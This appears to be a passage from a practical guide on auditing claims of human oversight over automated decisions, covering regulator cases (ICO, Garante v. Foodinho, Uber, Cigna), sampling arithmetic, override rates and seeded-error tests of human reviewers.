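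The EDPS states that the checklist is not a formal compliance tool, so the boxes an EU institution ticks or leaves blank do not prove whether it complies with the law. An auditor can still ask for the document behind each tick, as the OCC's examiners did with their questionnaire. For example, an institution that has ticked the item on recording overrides should be able to produce the records the same day.

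### Employers who believed their managers decided

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers about the software they used in recruitment. It concluded in *Recruitment rewired*, its report of 31 March 2026, that many of these employers were probably making solely automated decisions.

Most of the employers believed that people made their selection decisions. They generally told the ICO that hiring managers had to review candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and select by hand who went through to the next stage. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people had applied. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates ranked near the bottom.

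In one of the ICO's case studies, software marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open everyone's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classifies the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, although the manager clicked the button to reject them.

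The volume of applications explains much of this. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 trainee posts. If a manager needed five minutes to read each candidate's answers, reading them all would take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. Reading only the 500 with the highest scores would take about one week.

The case study also shows that an investigator should check the rejected candidates' files, because those are the ones that could disprove the employer's claim that people made the decisions. The successful candidates' files would contain real human decisions, with notes from managers who compared scores, answers and CVs, so an investigator who sampled only these would conclude that the claim was true.

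Some employers automatically rejected applicants based on yes-or-no questions at the start of the process, such as whether they had the right to work in the UK. The ICO does not regard these rejections as decisions in the legal sense, because the software only applies a fixed rule and does not evaluate the candidate. An investigator has to exclude them before counting the rejections that depended on a score.

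Because the employers wrongly believed that they were not making automated decisions, they had not set up the safeguards that the law requires for such decisions. Some had not completed a full impact assessment, and many of the assessments that the ICO reviewed lacked required content. Many employers did have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on.

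The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO says that its work was neither an audit nor an investigation. It doesn't name the employers or give a number for "many". Such a sample can show that a practice exists and that firms can sincerely misjudge it, but not how common the practice is among British employers. The wider picture could be worse, because firms that were confident about their hiring may have been more willing to talk. It could also be better, because the ICO set out to look at major employers, which have the most applications to process and the strongest reason to automate. The ICO did not study outcomes, so its findings don't show how many rejected candidates a careful manager would have kept.

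In a draft impact assessment, the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. But the survey covered organisations that use AI for any purpose, including many that don't use it to make decisions about people.

The survey and the recruitment findings can both be correct, because the manager who glances at the red candidates could honestly answer that the company checks its software's outputs. The survey's 84% figure comes from asking organisations about their own practice, which auditors call inquiry and consider the weakest kind of evidence. Each organisation also decided for itself what counted as checking.

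The ICO's impact assessment relies too much, in one place, on how organisations classify their own systems. In 2024, 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as decision support, and infers that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems retain some human involvement. But most of the employers in its recruitment work had also classified their tools as decision support, and the ICO thought many of them were wrong.

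The ICO then asked employers to review their processes and either give every candidate a meaningful human review at each stage or accept that the software decides and provide the legal safeguards. The law firm DLA Piper reads the report as a strong signal that enforcement may follow. It expects many employers to choose the safeguards, because reviewing every application properly is so demanding. If DLA Piper is right, many employers will respond to the ICO's work by dropping their claim of human oversight, and fewer will introduce meaningful review. Candidates could still benefit, since they would learn that software had rejected them and could ask for a person to look again.

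### Foodinho's evidence of human review

The Garante began inspecting Foodinho again in December 2022, and this time the company tried to prove its claim with data. The case began with news reports about a rider who had died after a road accident in Florence during a delivery. His account then received an automatic deactivation message. Foodinho said that an employee had deactivated the account by hand so that nobody else could use it, and that the system had sent the message in error.

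A special unit of Italy's financial police visited a delivery company twice for the Garante, the country's data protection authority. A third visit followed in July 2023 after someone reported the company's app to the authority. The inspectors watched staff search the platform, counted accounts and exported database tables. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) records that the company deactivated 6,369 riders' accounts during 2022 and blocked accounts 53,861 times.

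Foodinho denied making any solely automated decisions. It said that staff manually verified the data before deactivating an account and also intervened in the scoring system, and it submitted an expert report to support this. The Garante compared the report with the inspection records and found several faults.

Foodinho presented 198 manual changes, which the experts had found across Italy in seven days, as significant human supervision of the riders' scores. The changes were corrections to scores and adjustments to shifts, such as extra places in a busy time slot. They did not show that anyone had taken part in assigning the scores originally. The number was also tiny for a company with 36,545 riders who had made at least one delivery that year.

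The experts had also calculated the average rate at which staff checked documents when new riders signed up, and concluded that people could have worked at that speed. The Garante looked at the detailed data and found peaks well above the rate that the experts themselves considered humanly possible. An average can hide such peaks. A team that checks 20 documents an hour for nine hours and 600 in the tenth averages 78 an hour, which may look achievable despite the implausible final hour.

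The experts argued that there were few enough deactivations for people to handle. They had counted 3,768 between 1 March and 20 December 2022, or about 13 a day. The inspectors' figure for the whole year averages about 17 a day, nearly 40% more, and the Garante also counted the 53,861 blocks as part of the operators' workload.

The most serious fault was in the database query that selected deactivations for the experts to examine. It returned only records that contained an operator's email address in a particular format, so it would have left out the record of any account the system had deactivated without an operator. The experts could therefore find only deactivations by people, however many the software had carried out alone.

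An investigator without technical help might have accepted the report, because its figures were presumably accurate for the records it covered. The Garante noticed the problem because it had obtained the query as well as the results.

The same files contradicted other parts of the company's account. Foodinho had said that it did not deactivate or block riders in Italy for reassigning too many orders, but its operators had entered reassignments as the reason in some cases. It had also said that outside call centres only helped new riders to register and provided live support, but the records showed that call centre staff had deactivated many accounts. People had made those decisions, but the Garante found no evidence that the company had given them proper instructions for deactivating accounts before February 2024.

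The inspectors also found a second rating for each rider, which the app had set at 4.5 for everyone since 2021. Foodinho learned of this rating only through the inspection, which weakens any claim that its staff oversee the scores in its system.

The Garante also argued that some grounds for deactivation left people nothing to decide. For example, a rider's account had booked two shifts on different days within a second, which suggested that a bot was booking them. This argument is weaker than the others, because a reviewer could still check whether a fault in the app had produced the timing. Facial recognition bugs at Foodinho had already put riders at risk of being blocked without justification. But the company had given no evidence that its reviewers checked for such faults.

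Foodinho said that it didn't need an impact assessment for the scores or deactivations because it had shown that these weren't automated. This reasoning was circular, because the company should have described its claimed human review in that assessment.

In November 2024, the Garante concluded that scoring, order assignment, account blocking and some kinds of disconnection were solely automated, but it did not find that every deactivation was. It fined Foodinho €5 million, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches*. The fine again covered many other violations, including unlawful facial recognition.

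The Garante also ordered Foodinho to train its operators and let them disregard the algorithm's output, so that they would not rely on it automatically. The company had 60 days to start checking the accuracy of its algorithms' results and another 90 to finish. These orders address the operators' competence and authority. The Garante would have to return and examine new cases to find out whether the operators then used that authority.

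The Garante's 2021 order against Foodinho took years to become final. A Milan court annulled it in April 2022, and Italy's highest court reversed that ruling in September 2023. The order became final only because Foodinho did not take the case back to the lower court. According to the Garante, most of the practices it objected to in 2024 were still going on despite the 2021 order.

### Uber, Ola and the burden of proof

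In the Netherlands, drivers took the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to court themselves. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, analyses three rulings that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave in these cases on 4 April 2023.

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and told them that its decision was final. It argued that the decisions were not solely automated because employees in its Risk team had been involved. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court rejected this "human in the loop" defence and found that the reviews were only a symbolic act. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account, also reports that the court considered the deactivations solely automated.

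WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on the case notes that Uber gave no examples or numbers of drivers whom the Risk team had contacted before it decided whether to deactivate them permanently. Such conversations would have been good evidence that the team influenced decisions, because a driver might have explained a suspicious trip and kept the account. According to the entry, the court found meaningful human intervention in every case, which conflicts with the other two accounts. The entry may have included findings from the lower court's earlier ruling, which the appeal overturned.

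In both countries, the company had to support its claim with evidence. The GDPR requires firms to demonstrate that they comply, and the Garante repeatedly found that Foodinho had "not demonstrated" a meaningful human role. In another case against Foodinho in 2023, a court in Palermo said the company had asserted human intervention but not proved it. The court added that any intervention would have come when staff entered data or started the system, too early to affect the final decision.

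It makes sense to put this burden on the company, because riders and drivers can't see what happens inside it. Uber, for example, was in the best position to list the drivers its staff had talked to. But this limits what the rulings establish, because a company can lose either because its staff never looked at the cases or because they looked carefully and wrote nothing down. A firm that wants credit for real human review therefore has to record it at the time.

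The Dutch cases also dealt with explanations, which are separate from review. A company could tell a driver exactly which trips had raised a fraud score even though no employee had examined them, or its staff could review a case thoroughly and then refuse to explain the result. Either failure can break the law, but only the lack of review makes a claim of human oversight false.

Ola's case was mainly about explanations. Its drivers asked about the "fraud probability score" the company assigned them, their "earning profile" and how it allocated journeys, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on Ola. Metikoš reports that the court granted most of the Uber and Ola drivers' requests for information about the algorithms. It also held that trade secrets did not justify withholding information drivers needed to understand the decisions. With that information, a driver can point out an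 error that any real reviewer should have noticed and ask why nobody did.

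## Reading decision records: override rates, review times and samples

Before interviewing anyone, an investigator can use a firm's records to check whether its account of human review is possible. Most of the tests are simple arithmetic. In an invented example, a lender's AI system recommended refusing 12,000 loan applications in one quarter. The lender says that one of its four loan officers reviewed each recommendation before the refusal went out, and every file has a tick, an officer's name and a time. The officers overturned 120 of the recommendations.

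### Did the officers have time?

The quarter had 60 working days, and each of the four officers could spend about six hours a day on reviews. That makes 4 × 60 × 6 = 1,440 hours, or 86,400 minutes, which is about 7.2 minutes for each of the 12,000 files.

To judge whether 7.2 minutes is enough, the investigator can read ten of the files. If each takes about five minutes, the officers could have read everything, and the lender passes this test for the quarter as a whole.

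It may still fail on particular days. If 800 recommendations arrived on the Monday after a holiday and the refusals went out that evening, the four officers had 1.8 minutes for each. Foodinho's experts missed peaks like this because they averaged the company's document checks over a longer period.

According to the software's log, the median review lasted 40 seconds, so in at least 6,000 cases an officer spent 40 seconds or less on a file that takes five minutes to read. If every review had lasted 40 seconds, the reviews would have taken the officers about 33 minutes a day.

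But the median doesn't show what happened in the other half of the cases. The officers could have spent 40 seconds on each of 6,000 files and still had almost 14 minutes for each of the rest. That might be a sensible way to work, since an officer needs only a few seconds to confirm the refusal of a 17-year-old or of someone who applied twice on the same day. The investigator should ask how long each review took and compare that with the contents of the file. If the officers spent 40 seconds on both a three-page file and a 60-page file, they probably didn't read the long one.

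Short review times are stronger evidence of poor oversight than long ones are of careful oversight. An officer cannot read six months of bank statements in four seconds, but a file can stay open for ten minutes while the officer does something else.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published review times from internal documents of Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on the company's list of accepted diagnoses for that test or treatment. If it isn't, the system flags the claim, and a doctor employed by Cigna signs the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

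At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. The investigator could have seen the problem from the number of cases alone. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. A doctor who did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had less than ten seconds for each.

Former employees told the reporters that doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

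If so, Cigna decided the claims when it wrote the list, and its doctors' signatures made little difference to the outcome. In 2014, Cigna considered adding to the list a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for without review. In a company presentation, it estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save about $2.4 million. It then added the test.

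Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", and, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a spokesperson "categorically" rejected the description of the process. The company denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It also said the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. But Cigna did not answer the reporters' detailed questions about the numbers.

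The review times don't show how many of the denials were wrong, because a fixed list can be right in most cases. At least one was wrong. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a patient's vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so an investigator can't take a low number of successful appeals as evidence that the denials were correct.

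Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, interviewed Debby Day, who worked for the company for nearly 15 years. Day said her managers warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk being fired, although she was catching mistakes in patients' files, such as a wrong name or body part. The article, which the doctors' group PNHP republished, also describes company dashboards from early 2022 that set a handling time of four minutes for a request to approve care in advance. An investigator should ask for such targets because they show how much time the firm allows for a review.

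Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in a federal court in California in July 2023, according to Georgetown Law's list of the filings, *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corporation et al*. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of the claims but let those for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that they survived because Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the federal law on employee benefits and also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The second point hardly matters for human oversight, because a doctor who signs a denial without reading the file hasn't reviewed it, whether the denial came from an AI model or a printed list.

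By August 2026, only two of the six named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October for permission to represent other patients, and that the last brief on that question be due in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel case in Connecticut uses the same witnesses. Whether the doctors' signatures amounted to a review is still undecided.

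### How many files to read

The lender's log can't show what the officers thought about, so someone has to open the files. A computer can check all 12,000 cases for refusals that went out before the recorded time of review. The investigator needs a sample only for material that a person has to read, such as an officer's notes on the applicant's circumstances.

Suppose the investigator picks 60 files at random and finds evidence of a review in every one. Many of the other files could still lack a review. If a share p of all the files lacks one, the chance that a random sample of n files includes none of them is (1 − p)^n, which is 4.6% for p = 5% and n = 60. At 95% confidence, the investigator can rule out only failure rates of about 4.9% or more, so as many as 580 of the 12,000 applicants may have been refused without a review.

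To find out how many files are enough, the investigator chooses a confidence level C and the failure rate p to rule out, and solves for n:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a booklet for bank examiners, uses this formula. At 95% confidence, an examiner needs 59 files without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 5%, and 299 to rule out 1%. The OCC's April 2026 withdrawals did not include this booklet.

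The formula doesn't include the size of the whole group, so a sample of 299 files works as well for 12 million refusals as for 12,000, as long as the investigator picks the files at random. At ten minutes per file, reading them takes about 50 hours.

If one of the 299 files lacks a review, the investigator can no longer rule out a failure rate of 1%, because the highest plausible rate rises to about 1.6%, or 190 applicants. The OCC tells examiners to choose the confidence level and the tolerable rate before they select the files, and not to change them afterwards. Otherwise, an examiner who found a failure could raise the tolerable rate to 2% so that the sample still passed.

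The investigator should draw the sample from the list of refusal letters, because a refusal that skipped the review may be missing from the review log. The investigator, not the firm, should select the cases. The query behind Foodinho's expert report, for example, left out the automatic deactivations.

A sample of the whole office may also miss one careless officer. If one of the four skips the review in 10% of cases and the others never do, the overall failure rate is 2.5%, and a random sample of 60 files has a 22% chance of containing no failures. To rule out a 5% failure rate for each officer separately, the investigator needs 59 files from each, or 236 in total.

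Random samples are inefficient if the investigator already suspects where the problems are. In a targeted sample, which the OCC calls judgmental, the investigator chooses the files that look worst, such as the longest ones, those that officers reviewed fastest or closed late on a Friday, and those of applicants who complained. If nobody read these files, the claim that an officer reviewed every refusal is false, and the investigator may need only an afternoon to find this out.

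But the investigator can't use a targeted sample to estimate how common the problem is. In one of the OCC's hypothetical examples, examiners choose 24 loans from a group of 100 and find that the bank has put five in the wrong accounting category. At that rate, about 21 loans in the whole group would be misclassified. However, the examiners had chosen four of the 24 because they looked the most suspicious, and all four were misclassified. They found only one error among the other 20.

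A targeted sample is the quicker way to disprove the lender's claim, but a random sample is needed to support it or to estimate how many applicants were affected. An investigator with enough time can take both and report the results separately.

### What an override rate can show

The officers overturned 120 of the 12,000 recommendations, an override rate of 1%. Whether that is a good sign depends on three other numbers:

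override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Here e is the system's error rate, the share of its recommendations that are wrong. The officers catch a share d of these errors and wrongly change a share f of the correct recommendations. An investigator who knows only the override rate can't work out e, d or f, as the table shows.

| System's error rate (e) | Errors caught (d) | Correct outputs wrongly changed (f) | Overrides | Wrong refusals that stand |
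|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| 5% | 20% | 0 | 120 | 480 |
| 20% | 5% | 0 | 120 | 2,280 |
| 1% | 50% | about 0.5% | 120, half of them mistaken | 60 |

In the top row, the officers are perfect. In the third, they are nearly useless, and 2,280 people don't get a loan they should have got. The lender would report the same override rate to its supervisor in both cases.

Bank supervisors have tended to worry about high override rates, and data protection authorities more about reviewers who almost never disagree with the system. Under the 2011 guidance, which the FDIC shared with the other US banking agencies until April 2026, a high override rate is often a sign that the model needs revision. In a 2019 post summarised by Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog, the ICO asked firms to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed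 its outputs. The law may treat these reviewers' decisions as solely automated.

The bank supervisors are worried about e in the formula, and the data protection authorities about d. The EDPS checklist covers both. It suggests override frequency as a measure of how well oversight works, but also warns that a system which needs frequent intervention is deficient and should not go into use until its risks have been dealt with.

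The bank supervisors' inference is safer. If officers never change a correct recommendation (f = 0), the override rate can't be higher than the error rate, so a lender with an 8% override rate has a system that is wrong at least 8% of the time. If f isn't zero, some overrides are mistakes, which is also a problem. A low override rate doesn't support a similar conclusion, because either a good system or inattentive officers could produce it.

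An override rate of zero is suspicious. If the credit model wrongly refused only 0.5% of the 12,000 applicants, that would be 60 people, and officers who caught half of these errors would have made 30 overrides. If they made none, either the model was almost perfect, which few credit models are, or the officers caught almost none of its errors.

The ICO's wording also allows for reviewers who agree with a good system and can show how they reached their decisions. An investigator shouldn't treat a low override rate as proof of a violation, but it is a good reason to look at the files.

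The lender's log may contain more information than the overall override rate. Suppose the lender randomly assigned 3,000 files to each of four officers, and one officer made all 120 overrides. The system should have been wrong about equally often in each officer's files, so the difference probably comes from the officers. The investigator can reread the 120 files to check whether the overrides were correct. If they were, the system was wrong in at least 4% of that officer's cases, and the other three officers probably let through about 360 wrong refusals. If they were mistaken, that officer needs training, despite having seemed the most careful.

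The officers' pay also affects how to read the rate. The OCC's withdrawn booklet quotes a warning from the 2011 guidance that users are less likely to challenge a model's result when it benefits them. If the lender pays its officers a bonus for each loan, they have a reason to overturn refusals but little reason to question the system's approvals. Their override rate on refusals could then suggest careful review even if they accept every approval without reading it.

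### Blind re-review

To estimate the system's error rate, the investigator can have experienced loan officers decide a random sample of the 12,000 cases again. They should see the whole file but neither the AI's recommendation nor the first officer's decision, because automation bias could otherwise lead them to repeat the same mistakes. The investigator also has to mix in applications that the system recommended approving, because reviewers who saw only recommended refusals would soon guess the expected answer.

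Suppose the new reviewers would have approved 15 of 300 applicants whom the system recommended refusing, which suggests an error rate of 5%. If none of the officers' overrides were mistaken, their override rate of 1% means that they caught about a fifth of the errors, as in the second row of the table. If the officers had caught every error, the new reviewers should have found about three errors instead of 15.

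With a sample of only 300, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 8%, so the officers may have caught as many as a third of the errors or as few as an eighth. In either case they missed most of them, which matters more for the lender's claim of human oversight than the exact figure.

Deciding what counts as an error is harder. Some of the 15 cases may only be differences of opinion between careful officers. The investigator can give each file to two people who work independently and count an error only when both would have approved the loan. With 300 approvals mixed in and ten minutes per file, each reviewer would need 100 hours. The total of 200 hours is a lot of work for an investigator, but only about a seventh of the 1,440 hours that the officers had for reviews in the quarter.

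The lender can't avoid this work by waiting to see who repays. Repayments by the 120 applicants whose refusals were overturned will eventually help to show whether those overrides were right, but the lender will never learn whether the other 11,880 would have repaid, because it didn't lend to them. The alternative is to measure d directly by planting known errors among the officers' cases.

### Records that look better than the reviews

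Review times depend on how the software measures them. An officer who opens a file just before lunch and closes it an hour later adds an hour-long review to the log. On a day with 50 files, one such review raises the average from 40 seconds to almost two minutes, although the median stays the same. A careful review may also appear to take five seconds if the officer reads the documents in another program and opens the review screen only to enter the decision. The investigator can ask for the log of which documents each officer opened, and can sit next to an officer for an hour to see how the software records time.

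Batch approval lets an officer select 50 refusals and confirm them with one click. Depending on the software, the log may then show 50 reviews in the same second, or 50 reviews of equal length that add up to the time since the previous click. Sorting the log by officer and time makes both patterns easy to find. If the officer read the 50 files beforehand, the software should have a record that the officer opened them.

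A written reason is better evidence of thought than a tick only if the officer didn't paste it in. To check for pasting, the investigator can count the different texts. If the officers explained 11,880 refusals with nine sentences, they probably chose them from a list, which isn't necessarily wrong, since many people are refused for the same reason. Checking the reasons against the files is more useful. An officer who wrote "insufficient income" about an applicant with a high income and large debts probably didn't read the application. Varied wording is weak evidence too, now that an officer can have a language model write a different reason for every file. A reason is more convincing if it mentions a relevant fact that the AI system didn't have.

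Managers who know supervisors distrust low override rates may also set a quota for overrides. Suppose the lender tells its officers to overturn 2% of the recommendations, or 240 cases. If the system makes 120 errors and the officers catch a fifth of them, they correct 24 wrong refusals and must overturn another 216 to meet the quota. They will probably choose applicants who just missed the cut-off, because those decisions are the easiest to defend. The override rate doubles, but the officers are no better at catching mistakes, and 216 people get loans they should have been refused.

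A minimum review time has a similar weakness, since officers can wait for it to pass and then click. An investigator who suspects that such rules are in place can look for reviews that end just after the minimum, or for officers who reach an override rate of almost exactly 2% every month and make most of their overrides in the last few days of the month.

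## Testing reviewers with known errors

The lender's records don't show how many wrong refusals its four loan officers catch. An investigator can measure this with seeded errors, which are known mistakes that look like ordinary cases. The investigator mixes them into the officers' work and counts how many the officers correct.

### Who runs such tests

The ICO's audit toolkit describes "mystery shopping" exercises in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". This could mean that the firm shows reviewers a wrong output to see whether they object, or argues with reviewers who have objected to see whether they give in. Either test would be useful, because reviewers need to notice mistakes and be confident enough to stand by their view. The toolkit lists the exercises among its "options to consider", so the ICO doesn't expect every firm to run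 them.

The EDPS checklist suggests that EU institutions regularly inject anomalies and record how accurately and quickly operators respond, provided the test doesn't affect the public or disrupt the operators' performance.

Both authorities leave the testing to the organisation that uses the AI. A supervisor can ask for the results, but an organisation that chooses its own test errors can choose ones that are easy to spot.

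Airport security has run such tests for much longer, and the EDPS recommends its method, threat image projection, as a model for AI oversight. Software adds a fictional gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns at once whether they caught it. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses this method and also sends role players through checkpoints with prohibited items, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*.

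In airport screening, a supervisor also runs its own tests. GAO reports that the Inspector General who audits the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, ran covert tests in 2017 and found deficiencies in the screeners' performance, but the detailed results are secret. Poor record-keeping can remove much of the value of even an established programme. GAO (2016) found that airports had sent the TSA incomplete results from threat image projection, partly because of incompatible software.

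A data protection authority would find it harder to test a lender this way. A role player can carry a fake gun to a checkpoint without the airport's help. But a fake loan applicant can't make the AI system recommend the wrong decision unless the investigator already knows of a weakness to exploit. So the investigator usually needs someone at the lender to insert the errors, and that person could warn the officers.

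### Planting 50 errors at the lender

Suppose the lender agrees to cooperate. The investigator takes 50 old applications from people who got a loan and repaid it, and replaces their names and other identifying details. The investigator then adds one mistake to each file, along with a recommendation to refuse the loan. In one file, the income is missing a digit, but the payslips show the correct figure. The evidence of the mistake has to be in the file, or no reviewer could find it. An experienced loan officer from outside the office checks that a careful reader would approve all 50.

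The investigator also adds 50 invented applications that the lender should refuse. Without them, an officer who approved everyone would get a perfect score.

The officers know that the lender runs such tests, but not when. The test files arrive in the normal queue throughout the quarter. A hidden tag stops the software from sending letters or paying out loans, and keeps the invented applicants out of the lender's statistics and model training data. The investigator records each decision, how long it took and which documents the officer opened. If the median review time rises from 40 seconds to five minutes during the test, somebody has probably warned the officers.

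Afterwards, the investigator tells the officers which cases were invented and asks them to explain their decisions. If an officer had a good reason to refuse one of the 50 applicants with seeded errors, that case was a bad test and shouldn't count.

In this example, all 50 test cases are valid, and the officers caught 12 of the 50 errors, or 24%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 37%, so even at the upper end, the officers miss more than six in ten errors.

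The lender can't credibly say that its officers protect applicants from most of the system's mistakes, though it can still say that an officer opened every file. If real errors are about as hard to spot as the seeded ones, and all 120 of the officers' overrides were correct, the system made about 500 wrong refusals in the quarter and 380 of them stood. Given the interval, the number that stood could be anywhere from about 200 to 740. Blind re-review suggested 480. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement makes both results more believable.

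A low catch rate doesn't prove that any particular decision was solely automated, since a careful reader can overlook a mistake. Review times can help show whether the officers read the files. If they typically spent six minutes on the errors they caught and 30 seconds on those they missed, they probably didn't read the second group of files. If they spent six minutes on both, they read the files and still agreed with the system, so more time would probably not help much.

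The investigator also needs to know how well the officers decide without the AI, because people miss many errors even when no machine has influenced them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 522 peer reviewers of scientific papers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors. Short training packages helped only modestly.

The EDPS checklist suggests a periodic test without the system, which provides this comparison. Suppose the officers get 50 similar files without a recommendation. If they approve 40, they can recognise a good applicant, and the recommendation is probably misleading them. If they approve only 15, they aren't good at judging applications, and the lender's problem is more incompetence than automation bias.

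### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have documented it in tasks such as airport baggage screening and radiology. After a long run of cases with nothing to find, people more readily say there is nothing there.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

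In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an earlier experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, although they knew the proportion in advance. Taking the majority view of seven students raised the miss rate, because most students misclassified the typical cancerous cell. Adding more reviewers may therefore help less than a firm expects if they all work in the same conditions and settle disagreements by vote.

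The same researchers then ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. In every version, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The workers also got feedback on images with known answers. When half of these known-answer images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, the workers missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images too.

Seeding many errors therefore overstates how well reviewers normally perform, because it makes them more alert than usual. At the lender, about 5% of the recommended refusals are wrong. Spreading 50 seeded errors over the quarter raises this to 5.4%, which the officers are unlikely to notice. If the investigator put all 50 into one day's 200 files, nearly a quarter of that day's refusals would be wrong, and the officers would soon start checking everything.

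The problem is harder to avoid with a very accurate system. If the system made only one mistake in 1,000 refusals, there would be 12 real errors in the quarter, and adding 50 known errors would make errors about five times as common. The measured catch rate would then probably be too high. As AI systems improve, it takes longer to test their human reviewers under realistic conditions.

A firm may still want to seed many known errors to keep its reviewers alert, as airports do. But a supervisor who relies on the result should check that the firm plans to keep doing so, because reviewers may become less attentive when seeding stops.

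### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Researchers have run similar tests on professionals in controlled experiments. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

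*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still misjudged more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British breast screening programme examine 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. For cancers that the software missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these scans slightly less intensively when using the AI.

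The readers coped better with false alarms. When the software flagged a healthy patient, their median rate of correctly clearing the patient rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. A false alarm gives the reader a specific spot to check, whereas nothing prompts them to look for a cancer that the software missed. An investigator should therefore seed both kinds of error where possible. At the lender, this would mean including wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals.

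The readers always worked without AI first, so practice or fatigue could explain part of the change. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* calls the work a pilot study and reports that the researchers urged caution in interpreting it.

Training people to use AI doesn't reliably prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. Only about 70% of the participants consulted the AI,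 according to NEJM Clinician.

The 73.3% is an average over all six patients, including the three with unaltered advice, so the errors probably did more damage in the cases that contained them. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, but the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result depends more on how doctors treat advice than on the model's quality.

Another 2025 study resembles the lender's test more closely. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with replies drafted by AI, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply with an error. According to a summary by epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts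 went out unedited. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, so a supervisor who had only asked them about their reviews would have got a reassuring answer.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. False alarms from the AI strongly affected the inexperienced readers. The share of these scans that they rated as completely normal fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while it stayed at 63.3% among the very experienced readers.

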